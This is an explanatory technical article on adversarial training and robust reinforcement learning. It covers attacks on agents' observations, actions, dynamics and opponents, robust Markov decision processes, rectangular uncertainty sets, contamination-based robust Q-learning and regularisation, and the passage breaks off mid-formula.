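# Adversarial training of reinforcement learning agents

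## Where a reinforcement learning agent can be attacked, and how it is trained to resist

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulation. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go and learned to control robots. They can also fail badly when conditions differ from those in training, for example if a sensor reads slightly wrong, the floor is more slippery than in the simulator, or an opponent plays in an unfamiliar way. Adversarial training is a family of methods meant to reduce such failures. While the agent learns, a second process searches for the conditions under which it does worst, and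 the agent then practises under those conditions.

### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

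For a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk, the state is the angle and speed of every joint, and the actions are the torques its motors apply. The physics, including the mass of the body and the friction of the floor, determines the transition probabilities. The reward might be the distance covered in each time step.

A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy for one episode produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

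$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the policy can expect when it starts in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the rest:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

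A close relative, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards.

A real robot's sensors produce observations, which may be incomplete or wrong. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to turn observations into actions. Some algorithms, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), train the network to estimate $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others, such as trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), adjust the policy directly.

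### Four ways in

In this field, an adversary is anything optimised to lower the agent's return. Suppose a robot has learned to walk. An adversary with access to its sensors could change the reading from one knee from 10 degrees to 12, even though the leg has not moved. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation affects the future only if it changes what the policy does. Such a change can be dangerous. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall. The adversary normally works under a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the altered observation may be from the true one.

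An adversary can also interfere with a robot's movement rather than its sensors, either by changing the torque between the controller and the motor or by pushing against a foot. The network still receives correct observations and selects sensible actions, but the robot's body ends up in a different position than intended. The attack can do damage without fooling the network because the interference directly changes the next state, which affects everything that follows.

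The third point of attack is the transition model. For example, carpet may become ice or the agent's torso may become heavier, and the change may last for the whole episode. Such changes can also arise without an attacker, since every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rates changes to the dynamics as a more realistic risk than attacks on observations or actions.

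Whether a disturbance is treated as a force or as a changed model is partly a matter of convenience. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which trains a robot while a learned adversary pushes it, treats extra friction as extra force at the points of contact, directed against the motion. But an adversary that can only alter the agent's actions can imitate a change in physics only if an altered action could have produced the same effect, as Schott and colleagues also note.

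The fourth way to attack an agent is easier to see in a board game. An opponent at Go cannot alter the agent's input or change the rules. It can only place stones to steer the game towards positions that the agent handles badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, beat the program KataGo this way with adversaries that lose to human amateurs.

For an agent, an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment's transition probabilities. The agent moves, the opponent replies, and the position after the reply is the next state. Likewise, if the agent's policy is fixed, the agent becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so standard algorithms can train it. An agent held fixed for this purpose is called the victim.

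Surveys often add the reward to the list of targets, as *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. Tampering with the reward corrupts learning, but it doesn't affect an agent that has finished learning, because that agent no longer uses the reward. It is a separate problem from the ones treated here.

### Maximising the worst case

Most of these defences pursue, exactly or approximately, one objective:

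$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[G\mid \pi,\xi\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is the adversary's choice (a rule for altering observations, a disturbance policy, a transition model or an opponent) and $\Xi$ is the set of available choices. The inner optimisation holds the policy fixed and searches for the $\xi$ that minimises expected return. The outer optimisation changes the policy to raise that minimum. The order matters because the adversary chooses $\xi$ in response to the policy, so a new policy may have a new worst case.

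An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the robot can choose between a long stride, which earns 100 on carpet and 20 on ice, and a shuffle, which earns 70 on carpet and 60 on ice. Training on carpet produces the stride, and so does training on a random mixture with ice in one episode out of ten, where the stride averages 92 and the shuffle 69. Training with the max-min objective produces the shuffle, however rare ice is, because its worst case is 60 and the stride's is 20. The shuffle earns 30 points less on carpet. In the field's terms, it has a lower natural return (the return when nobody attacks) and a higher robust return (the return under a stated attack with a stated budget).

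With two gaits and two floors anyone can read off the answer. With a neural network and continuous forces nobody can solve either optimisation exactly, and training alternates between them. A typical round goes like this:

1. Freeze the agent and improve the adversary, by following a gradient or by running reinforcement learning with the reward reversed.
2. Let the agent act while the adversary interferes, and record what happens.
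3. Update the agent's policy on those records, then go back to the first step.

Many methods replace the adversary's goal with one that is easier to compute. The framework of Schott and colleagues allows for this. For instance, the adversary may look for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most, regardless of how much reward the agent loses.

With any of these shortcuts, the inner search can miss the worst case. The agent then trains against an adversary that is too weak, and a test that uses the same search overestimates the agent's robust return. Leaving aside sampling error, a measured robust return is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case return, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

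The size of $\Xi$ needs as much care as the search. Training against an adversary with no power is ordinary reinforcement learning, while an adversary with unlimited power can stop the robot from walking at all, leaving it nothing to learn. Schott and colleagues write that with extremely large sets, the policy may end up giving every action equal probability. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes how attacks that are too strong destroy the learning signal, while those that are too weak teach little.

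### Why this is harder than defending a classifier

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where it is comparatively simple. For each labelled picture, the procedure finds the change within the budget $\varepsilon$ that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed picture with the old label. The correct answer is known, and a mistake on one picture has no effect on the next.

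A walking robot has no such label, because nobody can say which torque was right at a given moment, only how well the whole walk went. Mistakes also compound. One bad torque causes a stumble, which puts the robot in a posture it rarely met in training, and its next action is likely to be worse. Even if mistakes didn't compound, an attack that added a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step would leave the robot upright after 200 steps only about 13 per cent of the time.

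A further difficulty is that an agent, unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of pictures, collects its own training data, so any change to its policy also changes the data. If the adversary knocks the robot over within the first second of every episode, the agent gets plenty of experience of falling and none of walking. The adversary also has to keep learning, because attacks that worked on an earlier policy may fail against the current one.

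Unlike someone attacking a classifier, who has only one picture to work with, an adversary in a long episode can plan ahead, accepting no gain now for a larger one later. For example, it can shift the robot's weight a little at a time without slowing it, until a light push is enough to topple it. Schott and colleagues separate attacks that aim to change the agent's next decision from attacks that aim to lower its whole return. Planning the second type usually requires a separate, compute-intensive training run, though the finished adversary takes little compute to use. An agent trained only against step-by-step attacks has not been exposed to planned ones.

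Zhang and colleagues applied the adversarial training method used for classifiers directly to agents, mixing attacked states into the training data. In most of their environments, this either made training unstable and the agent worse or gave little protection against strong attacks. They also cite an earlier attempt by Behzadan and Munir on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. Adversarial training raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5, so the agent still clearly lost.

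### What the attacker knows

How much damage an attack can do depends on what the attacker can see of the agent. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each input affects the output. Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for access that lets the attacker feed the victim's network any input and read the output, but not see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the agent has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only watch the agent behave, or develop the attack on a substitute model, in which case it may not work on the victim. Schott and colleagues, however, classify attacks that query the network as black-box, so a claim of "black-box robustness" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which queries are allowed.

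Developers who train their own agent have white-box access to it and can train it against the strongest of these attackers, though they may not also test it against them. A defence may stop every earlier attack and still be weak, since none of those attacks was designed to get around it. The proper test is an adaptive attack, one optimised against the defended agent. For example, after Wang and colleagues blocked their first attack on KataGo with a hand-written rule, they trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a quite different way to win.

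### Two starting points

The idea of training a controller together with an opponent is older than deep learning. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (conference paper 2000, journal article 2005), Morimoto and Doya took it from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering for keeping machines stable when the model of the machine is inaccurate. H-infinity control treats the gap between model and reality as a disturbance $w$ that pushes on the system. A controller that can withstand the worst disturbance can also withstand the modelling error, provided the error is not too large.

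Morimoto and Doya turned this into a learning algorithm with three components, the actor-disturber-critic. The critic estimates the value function. The actor chooses the control input $u$, and learns to repeat what turned out better than the critic predicted. The disturber chooses $w$ and learns in the opposite direction. Both act on an augmented reward, with $x$ for the state and $\kappa$ for a constant:

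$$q=r(x,u)+\kappa^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The actor maximises the accumulated $q$ and the disturber minimises it. A large $w$ raises $q$, which penalises the disturber for every push, and this penalty replaces a fixed budget. If $\kappa$ is too small, the penalty is too weak for the problem to have a solution.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing up and hold upright. On a simplified linear version, the learned controller came close to the theoretical H-infinity solution. On the full problem, they trained with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then changed these to 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, while a controller from standard reinforcement learning failed. Although this was only one small simulated machine, the result already supported the field's hope that training against forces also protects against changed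 physics. It also showed the usual drawback, since the standard controller needed fewer swings under the original conditions.

Attacks on the observations of deep policies came later, out of computer vision. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C, and then altered the images that the finished agents received. They used the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single gradient computation for each image:

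$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The alteration $\eta$ moves every input value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss $J$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $x$ the image. In a classifier, $y$ would be the true label. A game has no true labels, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action as $y$, assuming that a well-trained agent usually prefers a good action. The attack therefore pushes the agent away from the action it would otherwise take.

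On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of $\varepsilon=0.001$ was in many cases enough to cut the return by half or more. That is less than half the gap between adjacent levels in an 8-bit image, so storing the altered image in that format would erase the attack. An attacker would therefore have to change the pixel values inside the program. A variant that changed a few pixels by a large amount did even more damage, and in Pong it drew a false ball below the real one. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable.

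Huang and colleagues then tested an attacker who had no access to the target agent's weights. They computed the alterations on another agent trained for the same game, with either the same algorithm or a different one. The attacks were weaker when computed on another agent, and weaker still when that agent used a different algorithm, but in most games even these lowered the return significantly, especially when larger alterations were allowed. All the attacks altered each frame separately, without planning ahead.

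## Planning for the worst transition model in an uncertainty set

A planner who is unsure of the transition probabilities can list every model that seems possible and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. A robust Markov decision process formalizes this by keeping the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process but replacing the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. The objective is the max-min one given earlier, where the adversary picks a model from $\mathcal{P}$ and must keep it for the whole episode.

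In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most later work uses a form that Grand-Clément traces to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

The uncertainty set usually comes from data. It contains every model within a certain distance of $\hat P$, the transition probabilities estimated from recorded transitions. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) gives two numerical examples where the best policy for the estimated model can do much worse after small changes in the probabilities. If the procedure that builds the set captures the true model 95 per cent of the time, the robust policy's expected return in the real system is no lower than the computed worst case with at least 95 per cent probability.

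### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing whole policies against whole models would take far too long, since even ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies. The 2005 papers break the problem into single steps. They assume that the adversary can choose the distribution over next states separately for each state and action, from a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The best worst-case value then satisfies

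$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,p\cdot V\right]$$

Here $p\cdot V$ is the average of $V$ over next states under the distribution $p$, and the reward $r(s,a)$ for now depends only on the state and action. The minimum is the only difference from ordinary planning.

The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed $p$, replacing $V$ with $W$ changes the bracket by at most $\gamma d$, since an average cannot change by more than the largest change among its terms. If every number in a set changes by at most $\gamma d$, so do the set's minimum and maximum. Applying the right-hand side to $V$ and $W$ therefore gives new guesses that differ by at most $\gamma d$. Because $\gamma$ is below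 1, repeating this step takes every starting guess to the same limit.

That argument is also an algorithm, robust value iteration:

1. Start with any values, for example zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ that makes $p\cdot V$ smallest, and compute $r(s,a)+\gamma\,p\cdot V$ with it.
3. Give each state the highest of these numbers among its actions.
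4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values hardly change, then choose in each state the action with the highest number.

Each sweep multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, cutting the error to a thousandth takes at most 688 sweeps, the same bound as for ordinary value iteration. Grand-Clément also gives a rule for stopping once a sweep changes no value by more than $\delta(1-\gamma)$, which guarantees that every value is within $\delta$ of the solution. The guarantee for the policy is weaker, because its worst-case return can fall short of the best by up to $2\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.98 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$.

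The algorithm needs a list of all the states and an explicit uncertainty set for each action. Neither is available for problems like controlling a walking robot, so methods for these problems have to estimate the worst case from samples.

### A choice that flips

An agent faces a single decision, with no immediate reward and no discounting. A risky action leads to a state worth 10 with estimated probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with estimated probability 0.1. A safe action is known to lead to a state worth 8. An ordinary planner compares the expected values, 9 and 8, and chooses the risky action.

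Now suppose the uncertainty set for the risky action contains every distribution within an L1 distance of 0.4 from the estimate. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Moving 0.2 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one changes both entries by 0.2, which reaches the 0.4 limit. The worst distribution therefore gives the good outcome a probability of 0.7 and the bad one 0.3. The risky action is then worth 7, so the robust planner chooses the safe action. The choice changes at a radius of 0.2, where both actions are worth 8.

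The loss equals the probability moved times the difference in value between the outcomes, here 0.2 × 10. If the bad outcome were worth 5, the risky action's value would fall only from 9.5 to 8.5, and it would still be the better choice. When the uncertainty sets have equal radii, robust planning most heavily penalises the actions whose outcomes differ most in value.

### Finding the worst distribution

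Robust value iteration has to solve the inner minimization problem for every state and action in every sweep, so its speed depends on the shape of the uncertainty sets.

For an L1 ball, the solution generalises the example. The planner ranks the next states by value and moves probability equal to half the radius from the best state to the worst. If the best state has less probability than that, the planner takes the rest from the second best, and so on. With values of 10, 6 and 0, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a radius of 0.4, the worst distribution is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the average value drops from 7.4 to 5.4.

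Another common uncertainty set puts a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. To find the worst case, the planner starts with every probability at its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the lowest-valued state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next lowest, and so on until none remains. If the set is a short list of candidate distributions, the planner computes the average next-state value under each one and keeps the smallest.

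Sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, need slightly more work. With a limit $\beta$ on the divergence from the estimate $\hat p$, the minimum equals

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\left[-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\beta\right]$$

This is a search for one number, $\lambda$, however many next states there are. The worst distribution is found by multiplying each estimated probability by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so low-valued states gain probability. In the example with values 10 and 0, a limit of about 0.154 gives the same 0.7 and 0.3 as the L1 ball. But if the estimate gives an outcome zero probability, multiplication leaves it at zero, whereas an L1 ball can make that outcome possible. A planner worried about accidents that never occurred in the data should therefore avoid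 this kind of Kullback-Leibler set, or first give every conceivable outcome some probability.

### Independent choices for each action or for each state

The rectangularity assumption lets the adversary choose the worst model piece by piece. It has two main versions. An (s,a)-rectangular set, the kind used so far, allows a separate choice for every state-action pair. An s-rectangular set allows a separate choice for every state, but one choice can fix the transitions for all actions in that state together. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Wiesemann and colleagues studied s-rectangular sets in 2013.

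The planner never needs to randomise when the uncertainty set belongs to the narrower, (s,a)-rectangular class. Each action then has its own worst case, so a mixture's worst-case value is the weighted average of the actions' worst-case values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Mixing can help with s-rectangular sets, because the actions in a state may depend on the same unknown.

One of Grand-Clément's examples works like a room with two exits. The first exit opens with probability $p$ and gives a reward of 1, and the second opens with probability $1-p$ and gives a reward of 2, where $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. After a failed attempt the agent tries again, with a discount factor of 1/2. An agent that always tries the same exit could get no reward, since the first never opens if $p=0$ and the second never opens if $p=1$. If the agent instead chooses at random on each attempt,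 trying the first exit with probability $\sqrt3-1$ (about 0.73), its expected return is about 0.85 whatever $p$ is.

The worst model in this example also has $p=\sqrt3-1$. Under that model both exits are worth 0.85, so every policy is optimal, including those that earn nothing under another $p$. If the uncertainty set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, the robust policy is always optimal for the worst model, but a policy that is optimal for the worst model need not be robust. An agent trained only in this model would have no reason to learn the protective mixture.

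Both versions correspond to stochastic games, which Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, two players' actions determine the rewards and the next state. In an (s,a)-rectangular problem the players take turns, as in chess, and the adversary sees the agent's action before picking the transition probabilities. In an s-rectangular problem the players move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

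The correspondence lets researchers use results from the older field of stochastic games. Grand-Clément uses it to show that, for finite (s,a)-rectangular sets, a deterministic policy without memory is optimal even when the objective is the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum. However, players in a stochastic game may react to the full history, while the adversary in a robust Markov decision process commits to one model at the start. With discounting and closed, convex, rectangular sets, this difference doesn't matter because neither side gains from memory. It can matter for average rewards in s-rectangular problems, because the strongest results on simultaneous games rely on strategies that depend on history.

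A convex set contains every mixture of its models. If an s-rectangular set isn't convex, a policy with memory can have a better worst-case return than any policy without it. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the agent returns to the levers from either state. The set contains just two models, which differ in which lever is the good one. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory pulls a lever at random each time and has a worst-case return of 2.37. A policy that picks a lever at random once, sees the result and then always pulls the good lever has a worst-case return of 4.29. If the set also contains the mixtures, the adversary can choose the model in which each lever leads to the reward half the time. Memory then doesn't help, because neither lever is better than the other.

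### Why a general set is hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be intractable. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Goh and colleagues in which the agent has no decisions to make.

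An agent moves between $n$ towns joined by one-way roads. It starts in its home town and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities out of each town must sum to 1, and in this uncertainty set the probabilities into each town must also sum to 1. The adversary lowers the return by keeping the agent away from home, but the second condition limits the average time between visits to $n$ steps, so the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can reach this bound only if the agent comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a round trip that visits every town once.

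Computing the worst case therefore determines whether the map contains such a round trip. Deciding this is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. The set in the proof is convex and its constraints are simple linear equations, but the condition on incoming roads makes the problem hard because it ties the transitions out of one town to those out of the others.

A rectangular set has no such ties, so the adversary's problem against a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the permitted transition probabilities. Standard dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind value iteration, can solve it.

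### What rectangularity costs

In practice, uncertainty about transitions in different states is often linked. A robot's designers may not know how slippery a floor is, but the friction is the same at every step. A rectangular set also includes transition models in which the floor is icy under the robot's left foot and rough under its right, and the planner must prepare for that combination if it hurts the robot most.

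A two-step example shows how much this can matter. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. In the first state the agent receives 10 if the coin shows heads, and in the next it receives 10 if the coin shows tails. Without discounting, the expected total is

$$10p+10(1-p)=10$$

whatever $p$ is. The agent faces no uncertainty about its expected return. A rectangular planner, however, takes the worst case separately in each state. It uses $p=0.3$ in the first state, for an expected 3, and $p=0.7$ in the second, for another 3, and reports a worst case of 6. Offered a certain 7 instead, it would accept and give up 3 for protection against a coin that cannot exist.

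Whether 6 is wrong depends on what the adversary can do. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can pick a new model from the set at every step, after seeing the current state, the worst case equals that of the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. So if the adversary can swap coins between the two tosses, 6 is the correct answer. Rectangular planning therefore suits disturbances that can change at every step, such as gusts of wind or a deliberate opponent, but it is too pessimistic about a constant that the designers haven't measured.

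### Sets that tie states together

Goyal and Grand-Clement tried to keep some of these ties without making the problem intractable. In their factor model, every transition distribution is a blend of a few underlying distributions $w_1,\dots,w_r$:

$$P(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i$$

The weights $u^i_{sa}$ are known, and the factors $w_i$ are uncertain. If two states both use a single factor $w$, the adversary must give them the same distribution, while the smallest rectangular set containing this uncertainty set would let it give them different ones. The adversary chooses each factor independently of the others, a condition known as r-rectangularity. Without that condition, any uncertainty set could be written in this form by using one factor for each state and action.

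For these sets, Goyal and Grand-Clement proved that a deterministic policy without memory is optimal and that a version of robust value iteration finds it. In their two numerical examples, this policy had a better return than the policy from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated model.

These results assume that the reward does not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, later showed that under this assumption, replacing a factor set with its smallest rectangular extension leaves the worst-case value of every memoryless policy unchanged. The adversary always chooses the factor $w_i$ that makes $w_i\cdot V$ smallest, whichever state uses it, so requiring states to share factors does not restrict it. The two sets in the 2018 experiments must therefore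 have allowed different distributions, because the ties between states can't by themselves explain the better returns.

The coin example violates the assumption because the reward depends on the outcome of the toss. Both states share one factor, the coin, but one gives a reward for heads and the other for tails. The adversary therefore benefits from a low $p$ in one state and a high $p$ in the other. This conflict is why the tie between the states is valuable to the agent and why the Bellman equation gives the wrong answer.

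In 2016 Mannor and colleagues proposed k-rectangular sets, in which the adversary's earlier choices may restrict its later ones, but its options in a given state can take at most $k$ different forms, whatever it has done before. One example is an adversary that may depart from the estimated model only a limited number of times. The planner adds a record of the adversary's current restrictions to the state and applies dynamic programming to the enlarged problem. The resulting policy depends on the past, and the enlarged problem grows with $k$. According to Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, researchers have studied these sets only for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

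The Bellman equation minimises separately in every state, so its answer is a true worst case only if a single model in the set achieves all those minima at once. In the coin example no model does, since one minimum needs $p=0.3$ and the other $p=0.7$. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, among convex sets, only rectangular ones contain such a model for every possible reward function, which limits the search for better sets. Grand-Clément presents a companion result that only s-rectangular convex sets guarantee, for all rewards and discount factors, a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

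Both theorems are about sets that must work for every reward function. A problem whose set is non-rectangular may still have a Bellman equation that gives the right answer, as happens with factor sets when rewards don't depend on the next state. Grand-Clément and colleagues add that planners can handle other cases with approximations, or with algorithms designed for one type of set.

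## Learning a robust policy from samples

Robust value iteration starts from an explicit set of transition models. An agent that learns by trial and error has only the transitions it has experienced, which all come from one environment. This is called the nominal environment and is usually a simulator. These transitions are enough for ordinary Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the target $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the highest $Q$ value in $s'$. A single $s'$ may be unusually good or bad, but these differences average out over many visits.

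The robust Bellman target contains a minimum over models that the agent never samples, and sampling error does not average out through a minimum. For example, suppose the agent builds a Kullback-Leibler set around each single transition. The estimate gives the observed next state $s'$ a probability of 1, and the set excludes any distribution that gives other states a positive probability. The set therefore contains only the estimate, and the agent does ordinary Q-learning, however large a divergence the designer allows.

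### The contamination model

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, chose an uncertainty set that a single sample can handle. In their R-contamination model, the next state comes from the nominal distribution with probability $1-R$ and from an arbitrary distribution $q$ with probability $R$:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a)=\left\{(1-R)\,P(\cdot|s,a)+R\,q\ :\ q\text{ any distribution over states}\right\}$$

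The worst $q$ always leads to the state with the lowest value. The nominal probabilities then matter only through an ordinary average, which single samples estimate without bias. The target becomes

$$r+\gamma\left[(1-R)V(s')+R\min_{x}V(x)\right]$$

With $r=0$, $\gamma=0.9$, $R=0.1$, $V(s')=10$ and a lowest state value of 0, the target falls from 9 to 8.1. The rest of Q-learning stays the same, and the agent doesn't need to store transition probabilities. Wang and Zou proved that the estimates converge to the robust $Q$ values if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

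The term $\gamma R\min V$ is the same for every state and action. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the robust policy is the best ordinary policy for a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$ this is 0.891, which cuts the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, from 100 steps to about 9. The agent thus prepares for arbitrary jumps by giving less weight to distant rewards. If episodes can end, the constant matters, because ending the episode also ends the adversary's interference.

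Wang and Zou note that the contamination set lies inside the set of all distributions within a total variation distance of $R$, which is an L1 distance of $2R$. A larger set can only lower the worst case, so the total variation set is at least as conservative, although Wang and Zou conclude that it is less so. For the earlier example with values of 10, 6 and 0 and an average of 7.4, contamination with $R=0.2$ gives 5.92 and the L1 ball of radius 0.4 gives 5.4. The L1 result is lower because the adversary takes probability from the best state, while contamination takes it from all states in proportion.

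Wang and Zou trained agents on two small benchmark tasks, Frozen Lake and Cart-Pole, in an environment with occasional random jumps and tested them without the jumps. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and its advantage grew with the mismatch between training and test. The theorem doesn't explain this gain. Every model in the contamination set keeps some of the random jumps from training, so the clean test environment lies outside the set. On a taxi task, they also tested agents against jumps to the lowest-valued state. Robust Q-learning earned more than RARL, which trains a robot against a learned adversary, but the test used exactly the disturbance that robust Q-learning's update assumes.

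*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a simple task to show how this caution can reduce reward. A can-collecting robot with a low battery can search or wait, and the uncertain probabilities of a successful search are 0.5 in the nominal environment. Ordinary Q-learning chose to search, while the robust versions chose to wait. Searching earned more when the test probabilities stayed close to 0.5. As the permitted deviation grew, the worst-case reward for searching dropped quickly and waiting became the better choice.

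With a neural network and a continuous state space, an algorithm cannot look up the lowest value over all states. Wang and Zou replaced this minimum with a smooth approximation and used a linear value function. Their proof for this case covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy and guarantees only that the error's gradient approaches zero. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts the contamination model to algorithms that adjust the policy directly. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the original update with a transformer encoder, a type of neural network.

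### How much data robustness needs

Robust learning need not require more data than ordinary learning. Wang and Zou showed that, for robust Q-learning to come within $\delta$ of the correct values with high probability, it is enough for the number of steps to be of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\delta^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. The bound matches one for ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor. Both bounds can be very large, since raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 100,000.

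Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied a learner that can request a sample from any state and action in the nominal environment. They found that the number of samples needed to learn a robust policy depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning when the set is based on total variation, but it can need far more when the set is based on the chi-squared divergence.

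Total variation sets seem favourable because they narrow the range of state values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary can always move a share $R$ of the probability to the worst state, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-R))$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, that is about 9, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary problem, so a lucky or unlucky sample distorts the estimate less.

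These results measure how much data is needed to find the best policy for a given set of environments. They do not show whether the real environment belongs to that set, and more samples from the simulator cannot determine this.

### Replacing the minimum with a penalty

Another way to avoid the inner minimum is to compute it once on paper. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, did this first for uncertain rewards. Suppose that in each state the adversary can change the list of rewards for the different actions by any vector of Euclidean length at most $\rho$. Its best attack points directly against the policy's action probabilities $\pi_s$ and lowers the expected reward by exactly

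$$\rho\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2$$

An agent can therefore solve the robust problem by training on the nominal rewards and subtracting this penalty, a technique called regularisation. With two actions, the norm is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and about 0.71 for one that picks each with equal probability. If the rewards are 2 and 1.9 and $\rho=1$, always taking the better action guarantees an expected reward of 1, while an even mixture guarantees about 1.24.

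Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a family of widely used algorithms, instead adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy $H$, which measures how random its actions are. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine proved that this bonus also corresponds exactly to a worst case over rewards. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with an explicit budget $b$. The adversary may cut the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ by $\Delta(s,a)$, provided that the average of

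$$\log\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta(s,a)/\alpha}\right)$$

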